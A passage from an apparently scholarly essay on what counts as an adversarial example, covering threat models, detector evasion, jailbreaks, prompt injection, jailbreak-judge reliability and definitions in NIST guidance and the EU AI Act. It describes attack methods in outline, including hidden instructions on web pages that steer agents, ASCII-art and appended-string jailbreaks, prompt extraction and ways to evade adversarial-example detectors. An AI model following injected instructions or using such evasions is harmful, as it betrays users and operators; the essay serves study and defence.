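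The people who posted the dragonfly pictures presumably just wanted to show a dragonfly, not to cause errors. Hendrycks and colleagues kept the pictures because a model got them wrong, and they describe such images as "chosen adversarially". Goodfellow made his choice before taking a picture. He looked for a setting that would fool the model, then photographed the apple in a mesh bag.

"Designed" should include selecting an existing input because a model is expected to get it wrong. An attacker who tries a thousand holiday photographs and submits the one that gets past a filter has caused the error as deliberately as one who arranges an apple in a bag. On this reading, the dragonfly photographs became adversarial examples for ResNet-50 only when researchers selected them for its mistakes, not when people posted them.

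An input can be deliberate even if the process that produced it didn't depend on the model's answers. A fraudster who blurs a bank's logo to get past a detector is acting deliberately, even if he never tests the detector. Dependence on the model's answers is therefore too narrow a criterion to replace intention. It excludes camera noise and snow and includes the ResNet-50 filter and gradient methods, but it also excludes the fraudster's image.

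### Goals, knowledge and abilities

To test a model against deliberate inputs, researchers have to specify a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Carlini and colleagues call for one even in work unrelated to security, because without it a claim that a model is "robust" is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

An attacker's goal includes whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. The attacker may also care about errors in only one direction. For example, malware authors want a detector to classify a malicious program as harmless, but they gain little from the opposite mistake.

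In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and parameters and can calculate gradients. A black-box attacker doesn't know the design or parameters, though Goodfellow complains that papers use "black-box" for very different amounts of access. The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) separates black-box attackers who see the model's confidence scores from those who see only its final label. Both kinds can search for an adversarial example by submitting one altered input after another, and recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

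An attacker who can't submit any queries can still use other models to craft adversarial examples. In an experiment that Goodfellow cites, researchers made images to fool four networks and then tested them on a fifth. The fifth network labeled between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, depending on which network the researchers held out.

Real attackers seldom have white-box access, but Carlini and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who do, because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge will also withstand one with less, and the reverse doesn't follow. They also cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even when everything about it is public except a small secret, such as a key, that its owner can easily replace.

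Abilities cover what the attacker can change. Someone who edits an image file controls every pixel, while someone standing in front of a camera controls only clothes, make-up and perhaps a printed object. Suppose two teams each report fooling a face-recognition door 90% of the time, one by editing the camera's files using the model's parameters and the other by wearing printed glasses. The second result is much more alarming. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, makes the general point that attack success rates can't be compared across different threat models or goals.

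A threat model also limits what counts as breaking a defence. If a defence's designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an attack that uses another kind of change may show that the defence is of little practical use, but according to Carlini and colleagues, it does not refute the claim.

### Sunglasses in front of a camera

*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports the conclusions of a July 2022 workshop on weaknesses in AI systems, held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a programme at Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. The report remarks on how unclear it is what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system, and gives the example of someone who wears sunglasses to make it harder for a face-recognition system to identify them. It is hard to separate a worrying attack from behaviour that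 the operator could have expected.

A person's purpose in wearing sunglasses is a separate question from the rules of the place where they wear them. Someone who puts on sunglasses because the sun is out has not designed an input, even if a shop's camera then fails to recognise them. If the same person wears the same glasses to avoid recognition, the resulting image is an adversarial example under the working definition, although the two images may be identical.

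Whether this is also a security problem depends on what the system is for. Musser and colleagues define a vulnerability as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit security policy. There may be no policy that requires passers-by on a public street to be recognisable, in which case wearing the sunglasses there violates nothing. An identity check requires people to show their faces, so wearing the sunglasses there would violate its policy.

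The reference standard may also differ. "Unknown person" is the wrong answer if the system is supposed to name everyone who passes, but it is correct if the specification requires "unknown" whenever the eyes are covered.

Vassilev and colleagues describe disguises at the other extreme. US state agencies used face recognition from the company ID.me to check people claiming unemployment benefits, and ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks or presented pictures, videos or deepfakes of other people. In another case, according to federal prosecutors, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get fake driver's licences verified. Wearing a wig is ordinary, but here it was part of an attack because he held up a fake licence with it.

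### Deliberate without being malicious

The word "adversary" suggests someone who means harm, and the literature sometimes treats intending a mistake as intending harm. Gilmer and colleagues adopt the definition in which the attacker intends the model to make a mistake, but a page later they paraphrase it as examples "intended to cause harm". The two definitions differ whenever someone has a good or at least harmless reason for wanting a model to fail.

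Security researchers are the clearest case of people who mean no harm but whose inputs are as deliberate as a criminal's. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. One of its categories covers attacks that academics carried out without malice, in some cases against systems in commercial use. These attacks show that the systems could be fooled, but they aren't evidence that criminals use the same methods.

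People who want to avoid surveillance also intend the error. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that can stop a face-recognition system from recognising the wearer or make it mistake the wearer for someone else. A protester who wants privacy needs only the first effect, while an intruder trying to open a door needs the second. The definition covers both, regardless of whether either should be stopped. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) goes further and treats the adversary as a possible ally. It attributes this shift partly to the scarcity of adversarial attacks on real systems, which led some researchers to look beyond purely technical questions of robustness.

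Some artists add faint changes to their images before posting them, hoping to spoil the training of any image generator that uses the images without permission. These changes may look the same as the panda's and may be calculated in much the same way. But they are meant to affect training, so they are a form of poisoning and fall outside the working definition.

The same file could still become an adversarial example. Suppose someone uploads the artist's picture to a trained model and asks for another in the same style, and the perturbation makes the model misidentify the style. The perturbation has then acted on the trained model through its input. If the artist also intended that effect, the picture fits the definition, even though the person who uploaded it wanted the model to succeed. The definition depends on the designer's intention, which the person who submits the input may know nothing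 about.

### Looking for design after the fact

An investigator who finds a misclassified file usually can't ask its maker what it was for, but the perturbation may give some evidence. Suppose the investigator has a 784-pixel digit, its clean original and the model. They can calculate the gradient at the original and compare its sign at each pixel with the direction of the change. If the directions were random, about 392 would match, with a standard deviation of 14. With the fast gradient sign method, all of them would match, apart from pixels already at the limit of black or white. Even 500 matches would be almost eight standard deviations above the chance level.

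That would be strong evidence that someone had used this model or a similar one to make the file. It wouldn't show whether the maker was a criminal or a researcher preparing training data. It also requires a clean original, which an apple in a bag doesn't have.

The larger problem is that real attackers may not leave this kind of pattern. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) looked for real cases. According to Apruzzese's 2023 slides, they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Among the pages about which the detector was uncertain, they identified 100 that evaded it. The phishers had used simple methods such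 as cropping, masking and blurring images. Vassilev and colleagues give the number of uncertain pages as 4,600, while the slides give 9,000 for July 2022 alone, but both numbers are consistent with this finding.

The people who made those pages almost certainly had malicious intent, but it is much less clear whether they meant to fool the detector. A phisher may blur a logo to fool a model, or may simply have copied a poor image. One company's data also can't show what attackers do everywhere, and a careful gradient attack would be harder to notice. Even so, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which studies network intrusion detection systems, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues as having found no concrete evidence that any real attacker had used gradients to evade such a system. It describes blind changes, made without knowledge of the model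 or any queries to it, as the most practical attacks.

Query logs can help show that an input was deliberate when the attacker has to experiment on the model. Several hundred nearly identical pictures from one account, each slightly altered after the model's last answer, look like a black-box search. Frames from a fixed security camera are also nearly identical, but the differences between them don't depend on the model's answers. The log will contain nothing unusual if the attacker worked on a stand-in model and submitted only the result.

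Repeated submission of one successful input is a different sort of evidence that the input is deliberate. The input may be a natural photograph, so an investigator could learn a great deal from a record of its use but nothing from its pixels. The investigator would first have to rule out innocent explanations, such as an app that automatically resends a failed upload.

### Detectors and attackers who adapt

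Automatic detectors do well against attackers who don't know about them. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any fixed procedure for making adversarial examples produces inputs with some statistical pattern, and a defender who collects enough of these inputs can train a model to recognise the pattern. This works only if the attacker has to choose a procedure before the defender trains the detector. Once the attacker's procedure takes the detector into account, there is no fixed pattern to learn. For example, an attacker using gradients can add the detector's score to the quantity they minimise and search for an image that fools both the detector and the classifier.

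In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting adversarial examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite this result along with later work showing that detecting adversarial examples is as difficult as building a classifier that resists them. Carlini and colleagues therefore see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner had included such an attacker only to show that some detectors failed even this weaker test. They later regretted not saying so, because other researchers cited their paper to support using the test.

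Detectors that compare each query with earlier ones have a similar weakness. During the search, an attacker can limit the perturbation to the centre of a picture and replace the borders to make the queries harder to match. Restoring the original borders at the end gives an adversarial example within the L∞ budget.

If attacks are rare, even a good detector gives only weak evidence that a particular input is adversarial. Suppose it flags 95% of adversarial examples and 1% of clean inputs, and one input in 10,000 is adversarial. Among a million inputs, it would flag 95 of the 100 adversarial ones and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged inputs would be adversarial. To accuse someone of designing an input, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the account's history or what the person stood to gain from the error.

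## The definition applied to language models

Unlike a classifier, a language model returns text of any length, and most questions have many acceptable answers. Some systems, called agents, also let the model use tools, for example to open web pages or send messages.

A jailbreak is an attack meant to make a language model produce what its restrictions forbid. A prompt injection is an attack that mixes untrusted text with the instructions the model is supposed to follow.

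### Who writes the attack

In their NIST glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define a direct prompting attack as one that the system's main user carries out through ordinary queries. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The injection is direct if the main user supplies the untrusted text, and indirect if the attacker controls something the model consults while running, such as a web page or a document in a company's files.

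The terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" overlap. Suppose a furniture shop tells its chatbot to discuss only furniture, and a customer types text that overrides this instruction and gets the chatbot to write a love poem. This is a direct prompt injection, and by NIST's wording it is also a jailbreak, although the poem is harmless. If a model has no designer's prompt, there is nothing to inject text into, so a jailbreak of that model is not a prompt injection.

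In an indirect attack, the user is usually a victim. For example, a traveller asks an agent to compare hotels, and one hotel's page contains hidden instructions to recommend that hotel. The traveller's request is innocent, and only part of what the model reads is hostile. The working definition still covers this case because it depends on the intention of whoever designed the hostile part.

The same text can cause an error with or without an attacker. If a recipe page ends with "Email this to a friend" and a language model agent reading it sends the email, the agent has made an ordinary mistake. The page is an adversarial example only if its author wrote that line to make agents send emails.

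### Looking for the clean input

A plain request for something forbidden has no clean counterpart, because the user didn't create it by altering another input. If the model complies, it has failed on an unaltered input.

If a model refuses a request but answers it when the user appends a strange string, the request alone is the clean input and the string is the perturbation. This is the closest text equivalent of the panda example, because the model handles the original correctly and a person reading the altered version still sees the same request.

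If an attacker hides an instruction in an existing web page, the altered page can be compared with its earlier version. If the attacker wrote the whole page, there is no earlier version, but an experimenter can still delete the instruction and run the agent again as a control.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a jailbreak attack as a transformation that turns a base request P into a prompt P′. They explicitly allow the transformation that leaves P unchanged, so a perturbation of zero can be an attack. This lets them compare elaborate jailbreaks with sending the base request as it is.

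| Attack | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forbidden request | No | Yes, if the user means to get an answer that breaks the policy |
| Jailbreak that adds a short string to a refused request | Yes, if the string counts as a slight change | Yes |
| Jailbreak written from scratch | No | Yes |
| Direct prompt injection | Only if it slightly alters a message the model handles correctly | Yes |
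| Indirect prompt injection | Only if it slightly alters an existing page or document | Yes |

Whether the first row fits the definition depends on what the user knows. A user who doesn't know that a policy forbids the answer has not designed an attack by asking for it.

Data extraction also becomes harder to classify. It doesn't generally require a mistake, but if a designer tells a model to keep its instructions secret and a user gets it to reveal them, the output is incorrect by the designer's standard. This attack, which NIST calls prompt extraction, therefore fits the broad definition.

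Vassilev and colleagues list evasion, the category that covers adversarial examples, as an attack on predictive AI but not on generative AI. Their classification therefore separates jailbreaks from adversarial examples, although the broad definition covers both.

### How much the text may change

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number from a vocabulary list. These numbers are arbitrary labels, and tokens 500 and 501 may have unrelated meanings, so subtracting one text from another, as researchers do with images, gives a meaningless result. Inserting one word near the beginning also shifts every later token by at least one place.

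Edit distance avoids the subtraction by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "The bank has not approved the loan" to "The bank has now approved the loan" takes one substitution and reverses the meaning. "The loan application was turned down" means almost the same as the first sentence but is many edits away from it. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to both norms and edit distance as ways of comparing a model's answers, and the objection applies equally to inputs.

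Requiring the meaning to stay the same is closer to what Goodfellow wanted from a norm ball, because it lets the researcher reuse the original's correct answer. If someone rewords a favourable film review without changing its meaning, a classifier should still label it favourable. But a person or another model has to judge whether the meaning is the same, and others may dispute that judgment.

Most research on jailbreaks sets no limit on how far x′ can be from x. For images, such a limit is meant to keep the correct label the same, but Rando and colleagues explain that a language model should never produce a harmful output, whatever the input. In the earlier notation, c(x) and c(x′) are both "refuse", so x′ does not need to be close to x for them to match.

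This reasoning has two weaknesses. The first, which Rando and colleagues acknowledge, is that a user can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. The output contains forbidden material, but the user already had it, so the attack reveals no meaningful new vulnerability. Rando and colleagues find no clear universal standard for which attacks should count.

The second weakness concerns agents, whose correct output does depend on the input. Sending an email, for example, is correct if the user asked for it and wrong if the request appeared only on a web page.

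A limit also helps researchers check their experiments. An attacker allowed to change an image without limit can always fool the classifier, so if a defence survives such an attack, the test is probably flawed. Schwinn and colleagues note that this check doesn't carry over to language models, because even unlimited attacks could not break them without considerable human effort. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers could define a similar limit for text, such as a fixed-length prefix or a cap on changes to a sentence, but say the field has largely avoided doing so.

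### Pictures shown to a language model

Some language models accept pictures as well as text, and the older definition still works for the pictures. An attacker can add a faint pattern to a clean photograph and submit the result with a question. The perturbation and its budget mean the same as they do for a classifier.

The attacker can also use gradients more easily on images than on text. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace a token with another token, and Rando and colleagues report that this makes gradient methods less effective on text. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* reported in 2023 that automated attacks on text were unreliable, but that perturbing the image easily made image-and-text models misbehave.

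An adversarial pattern added to an image may change a language model's answer to "What animal is this?" from "panda" to "gibbon", and evaluators can score this attack as they would for a classifier. An input meant to make the model write something forbidden still fits the narrow definition, but evaluators have to judge the output against a policy instead of a correct label.

A user who uploads the picture doesn't need to keep the pattern faint, but someone who posts a picture online for other people's agents to find may want it to look ordinary.

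### A policy in place of a label

The reference standard for a jailbreak is usually the developer's policy on what the model may write. For the furniture chatbot, it is the shop's instruction, and for the hotel comparison, it is what the traveller wanted. These standards can conflict, as with the love poem, which the customer asked for and which is an error only under the shop's instruction.

Chouldechova and colleagues separate the true success criterion, which they call s, from the judge J that an experimenter uses in its place. If the standard is a company's policy, s is the ruling an expert would give on whether a response violates it. Their example of a precise but bad criterion is one that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

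Chouldechova and colleagues found a less obvious mismatch in a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had written to match the usage policies of large AI companies. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for one request, would clearly not violate it for two, and would be borderline for seven. A high success rate on such requests is therefore poor evidence that a model violates the policy.

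Developers also restrict different things. Schwinn and colleagues observe that some tests treat reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, although some models have no explicit restriction against it and may do it without any attack. An overall score then depends both on how well a model follows its restrictions and on which restrictions its developer chose. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing each type of harm separately.

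Randomness also makes a language model's outputs hard to compare. Schwinn and colleagues start from a version of the prediction-change test, a general measure of robustness defined as the largest distance between the model's output for x and its output for any permitted alteration of x. But a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so its output for x is a distribution over possible answers. Two answers to the same unaltered request can differ, and one may be a refusal while the other is not.

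### How far the judge moves the score

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack gets a forbidden answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three ways of judging the answers.

The first way, keyword matching, counts a response as a success if it contains none of the phrases on a list of typical refusals. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. The third is a larger language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the written instructions of an evaluation method called StrongREJECT. It notes whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. The published formula combines these ratings:

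score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8

Here r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while s and c are the ratings for specificity and convincingness, from 1 to 5. (This s is unrelated to Chouldechova and colleagues' criterion.) A response counts as a success if it scores above 0.5. A single point on one scale can decide the result, since ratings of 3 and 3 give exactly 0.5, a failure, while 4 and 3 give 0.625, a success.

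The table gives success rates averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| All eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two of the three judges and last under the other. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of one model's 50 final responses to this attack merely translated the request back into English. Such responses contain no refusal, but they don't answer the request either.

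No judge was always the strictest. The classifier found no successes for fictional scenarios, while Qwen3 found 56 in 150 cases. Without independent labels for the individual responses, the disagreement can't show which judge is wrong. Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical significance. Qwen3-30B also helped produce some of the attacks it later judged.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six published judges against human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks, using the same underlying language model for the five judges that need one. On the first set, of 400 responses, the best judge, JADES, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES also came first on the second set, which matters because the researchers who designed JADES had also built the first set.

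The second set leaves out refusals, and people labeled 73 of its 330 responses as successful. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right on 85.5% of them, but calling every response a failure would have been right on 77.9%. Mu's figures imply that this judge marked 85 responses as successes, of which 30 were failures, and missed 18 real successes. The success rate it produced, 25.8%, is close to the true 22.1% only because the successes it missed partly offset the failures it counted as successes.

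Human labels are also imperfect. Three people labeled each response in the first set as "failed", "partially successful" or "successful", and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mu counted partial successes as successes, and a stricter definition of harm would have changed both the human labels and the scores.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It used 6,442 human-verified examples and found that language-model judges did only slightly better on average than a coin flip in tests involving attacks, and that they overestimated how often attacks succeeded. The paper's explanation is that researchers usually validate judges on fixed test sets, where the judges agree well with people, and then use them on attacks, where they don't. This may not fully explain the difference from Mu's results, since Mu's responses also came from attacks.

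A judge can also miss real jailbreaks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. It missed 33% of the biology jailbreaks and 11.4% of the cybersecurity ones, so comparing the two subjects would make biology look safer than it was.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors affect a comparison. If a is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

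measured rate = (share of real successes detected) × a + (share of failures wrongly counted) × (1 − a)

In their example, two systems have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On the first system, the judge detects 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 45% + 15% = 60%. On the second, it detects 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, so the measured rate is 38% + 8% = 46%. The second system looks safer only because the judge makes different mistakes on it.

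### How many attempts count as one attack

An attack success rate normally counts requests rather than responses. If the attacker may collect several responses to a request, one success is enough. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

For p = 1%, this gives 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 responses to each request with its own method and judged the most promising one, but generated only one response per request with the rival. If a single response has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. The two percentages therefore measure different things, and the gap between them doesn't show that the first method is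 better.

Nguyen and colleagues saw the ranking of two attacks reverse when they changed the number of attempts each one got. On one model, an attack that rewrites requests initially had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for the fictional scenarios. After they gave the fictional scenarios more responses and the rewriting attack fewer searches, the rewriting attack's rate was 16% and the fictional scenarios' rate was 66%.

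Llama 2, one of the three models, was also given the 50 requests without any attack. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under every judge. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under Qwen3. One researcher read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text containing words from the request.

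If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same picture, an input either fools it or doesn't. Here the same request failed when tried once but succeeded at least once in a hundred tries. A claim that a text is an adversarial example for a language model therefore needs to include a number of attempts or a probability. The deliberate act may also be the repetition, since nobody changed the wording of the request.

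### Are these problems really harder?

Rando and colleagues argued at the 2025 IEEE Deep Learning Security and Privacy workshop that adversarial problems with language models are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the earlier image problems.

The definition is less clear for language models than for images because "harmful" has no formal meaning and there is no agreed limit on the inputs attackers may use. Adversarial problems are also harder to solve because neither attackers nor defenders can search for the worst input as they could with images. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which human attackers outperformed automated methods. Without a strong automated attack, developers mostly train their models against attacks they already know.

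Evaluation is harder partly because judges make mistakes and attackers can fool them too. A defence could also get a perfect score by using the researchers' own judge to block every answer the judge considers harmful. A model that refuses everything would look just as safe. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

Their more pessimistic paper, *Position* (2025), appeared at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. The workshop version warned that another decade of work "may fail to produce meaningful progress", and the later title says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress".

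Rando and colleagues consider several objections, including that jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than image attacks. A classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" and never give a cat that label, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs. They answer that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what a model must never output or to check that it never does. Another objection is that newer models are harder to attack than older ones. They accept that this may generally be true, but say the progress is against typical attacks, with little improvement against the worst ones.

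Chouldechova and colleagues offer a better reply, although their paper criticizes how researchers compare attacks. They argue that success rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of quantity, with the same rule for counting attempts, and if the measurements are valid. To meet these conditions, researchers have to state the success criterion, the range of requests and the attacker's resources, and report the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. They can then use those error rates to correct the score. In the example with the two equally safe systems, where the judge counts 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, a score of 60% corresponds to a true rate of (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%.

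This addresses much of the complaint about definition, because it shows that the vagueness comes partly from researchers leaving their criteria unstated. It does less to address the complaint about evaluation. The correction requires reliable human labels for every system and attack, fails if people can't agree on what is harmful, and doesn't make strong attacks easier to find.

Rando and colleagues' own case studies also suggest that the first claim is too broad. *Position* marks "defining success" as a challenge for prompt injection, but says that the attacker's goal is often clear and that success can be measured directly, for example when an agent sends an unauthorised email. Judging whether a jailbreak succeeded can require much more knowledge, and Rando and colleagues note that even people have trouble telling whether instructions for building a bomb would work.

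## Definitions in technical standards and regulation

A company that sells an AI system may have to convince a customer or regulator that it has dealt with adversarial examples. It then takes its definition from a technical standard or a law, and these official definitions differ on the same elements as those in research papers.

Technical standards and guidance are voluntary unless a contract or law requires a company to follow them. They include guidance from NIST in the United States, international standards that ISO and IEC write together, and European standards from bodies such as ETSI. The European Union's AI Act is a law, and it has its own short description of adversarial examples.

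### The NIST glossary

In the glossary of their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues define an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" at deployment time. A testing sample is any input to the finished model, and deployment is when the model is in use. "Modified" implies an original, and "induces" excludes failed attempts. The definition doesn't limit the change or mention an attacker.

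The body of the report is less consistent. Its introduction to deployment-time attacks describes adversarial examples as similar to the original, for instance by some distance measure, and as changing the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. Taken literally, this excludes untargeted attacks, which the report includes a few pages later. The section on evasion describes the change as "often" minimal, so a small change is typical but not required.

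The glossary entry does not mention an attacker. This matters mainly when someone copies the entry into another document, where it could cover a picture spoiled by dust on the lens. Readers of the whole report know that its subject is attacks, because Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

The entry also does not separate adversarial examples from backdoors. A photograph of a sign with a sticker that triggers a backdoor fits the definition, because it is a modified sample that induces misclassification. Vassilev and colleagues, like Biggio and Roli, classify backdoors as poisoning. They describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data.

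The report's classification lists evasion as an attack on predictive AI only, but its section on evasion includes an attack on chatbots. In this attack, a user draws a forbidden word as a picture made of text characters, and the chatbot gives harmful information that it would have withheld if the user had typed the word. Vassilev and colleagues put the difference in meaning between the two prompts at exactly zero, although the texts look very different. The glossary's term "misbehavior" is broad enough to include this attack.

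### The wording of the AI Act

Article 15(5) of the *EU AI Act* (2024) refers to "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" and adds "adversarial examples or model evasion" in brackets. This wording is nearly the same as that of OpenAI's 2017 post. It requires that the input be designed to cause a mistake, but it doesn't require an original input, a limit on how much that input is changed, or success in causing the mistake.

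| Official wording | Altered original? | Limit on the change? | Must it succeed? | Intention? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, glossary | Required | None | Yes | Not mentioned |
| NIST, text on deployment-time attacks | Required | Similar to the original | Yes, with the output the attacker chose | Required |
| NIST, text on evasion | Required | None, though the change is "often" minimal | Yes | Required |
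| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Not required | None | No | Required |

The NIST glossary and the AI Act therefore classify some familiar cases differently.

| Input | NIST glossary | AI Act, Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Panda with a faint pattern, labeled "gibbon" | Yes | Yes |
| Panda with a faint pattern, still labeled "panda" | No | Yes |
| Goodfellow's photograph of an apple in a mesh bag | No | Yes |
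| Picture misclassified because of dust on the lens | Arguably | No |

The difference in the second row affects how a company keeps records. Suppose its system receives 10,000 doctored pictures in a month and misclassifies 50 of them. The system has received 50 adversarial examples under the NIST glossary's definition and 10,000 under the AI Act's wording. If a contract requires the company to report "every adversarial example", the number of pictures it must report depends on which definition applies.

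### ISO/IEC and ETSI

In October 2026, ISO and IEC published *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems*, an international standard that offers guidance on understanding, detecting and mitigating threats specific to AI throughout a system's life. ISO sells it for 204 Swiss francs, whereas the NIST report is free. A small supplier whose customer insists on the ISO/IEC terms therefore has to buy the standard to read the terms it has agreed to.

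ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) is a European Standard that covers deep neural networks, including generative AI. It treats "AI security" as part of cybersecurity. ETSI also has a technical specification for vocabulary, *AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025).

Harmonised standards matter most under the AI Act, and not every European Standard is one. Standards bodies write a harmonised standard for a particular law at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Estonian standards catalogue lists no directive or regulation for ETSI's 2025 standard. On that evidence, following it may be good practice but doesn't give a company this presumption under the AI Act.

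### Accidents and attacks in Article 15

Article 15 applies to high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and toys. Others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must meet the article's requirements. They don't apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2028 for regulated products.

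The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Paragraph 4 concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change the system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read these paragraphs as assigning failures with accidental causes to robustness and those with intentional causes to cybersecurity. Machine-learning researchers call resistance to adversarial examples "adversarial robustness", but most of that work comes under cybersecurity in the AI Act.

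The EU's expert group on AI included resistance to attacks under "technical robustness and safety" in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The Commission still treated it as part of robustness and accuracy in its 2020 white paper, but moved it to cybersecurity in its first draft of the AI Act. Recital 27, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, still uses "technical robustness" to include resistance to attempts to alter a system's use or performance. Nolte and colleagues think this wording is left over from the earlier documents.

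Readers who take "robustness" in the researchers' sense can misunderstand Article 15. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but it doesn't mention cybersecurity. A benchmark for performance in snow or with worn lenses clearly fits the paragraph, whereas one for adversarial examples may have to qualify under the "other" metrics.

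### One road sign, misread twice

Suppose cameras at a motorway's roadworks read the temporary speed signs, and an AI system sets the overhead displays to match. The system could be high-risk, because Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic. Over the winter, grime partly fills the gaps in the 3 on a 30 sign. Drivers can still see that it says 30, but the model reads it as 80, and the displays show approaching traffic a speed limit of 80.

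At another site, someone works out that the model will read 80 if the same gaps are filled with strips of grey tape, and fills them. The camera images from the two sites could be almost identical, and the road workers could be in almost the same danger.

| | Grime | Tape |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 15(4), robustness | 15(5), cybersecurity |
| Required level | "as resilient as possible" | "resilient" |
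| Measures | Technical and organisational | Technical, appropriate to the circumstances and risks |
| Examples in Article 15 | Backup or fail-safe plans | Measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks |

As worded, paragraph 5 requires an intention to change the system's output. A teenager who tapes over the sign to confuse drivers, without knowing that a camera reads it, has deliberately altered the sign but has no such intention. The tape then seems to be an inconsistency in the surroundings, which paragraph 4 covers. It is less clear whether paragraph 5 applies if a disgruntled employee of the motorway operator applies the tape, since an employee may be neither unauthorised nor a third party.

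Article 15 governs how the provider designs the system, so the provider has to prepare for both causes before anyone knows who altered a sign. Some measures help with both. For example, the system could compare each reading with the limit in the roadworks plan and refuse to display 80 where the plan has 30.

The tests would differ more than the measures. The provider could test for errors caused by grime by photographing a thousand dirty signs and counting the errors. To test for errors caused by tape, it has to search for the worst pattern, because an attacker can find a pattern too rare to appear in that sample and reproduce it on every sign.

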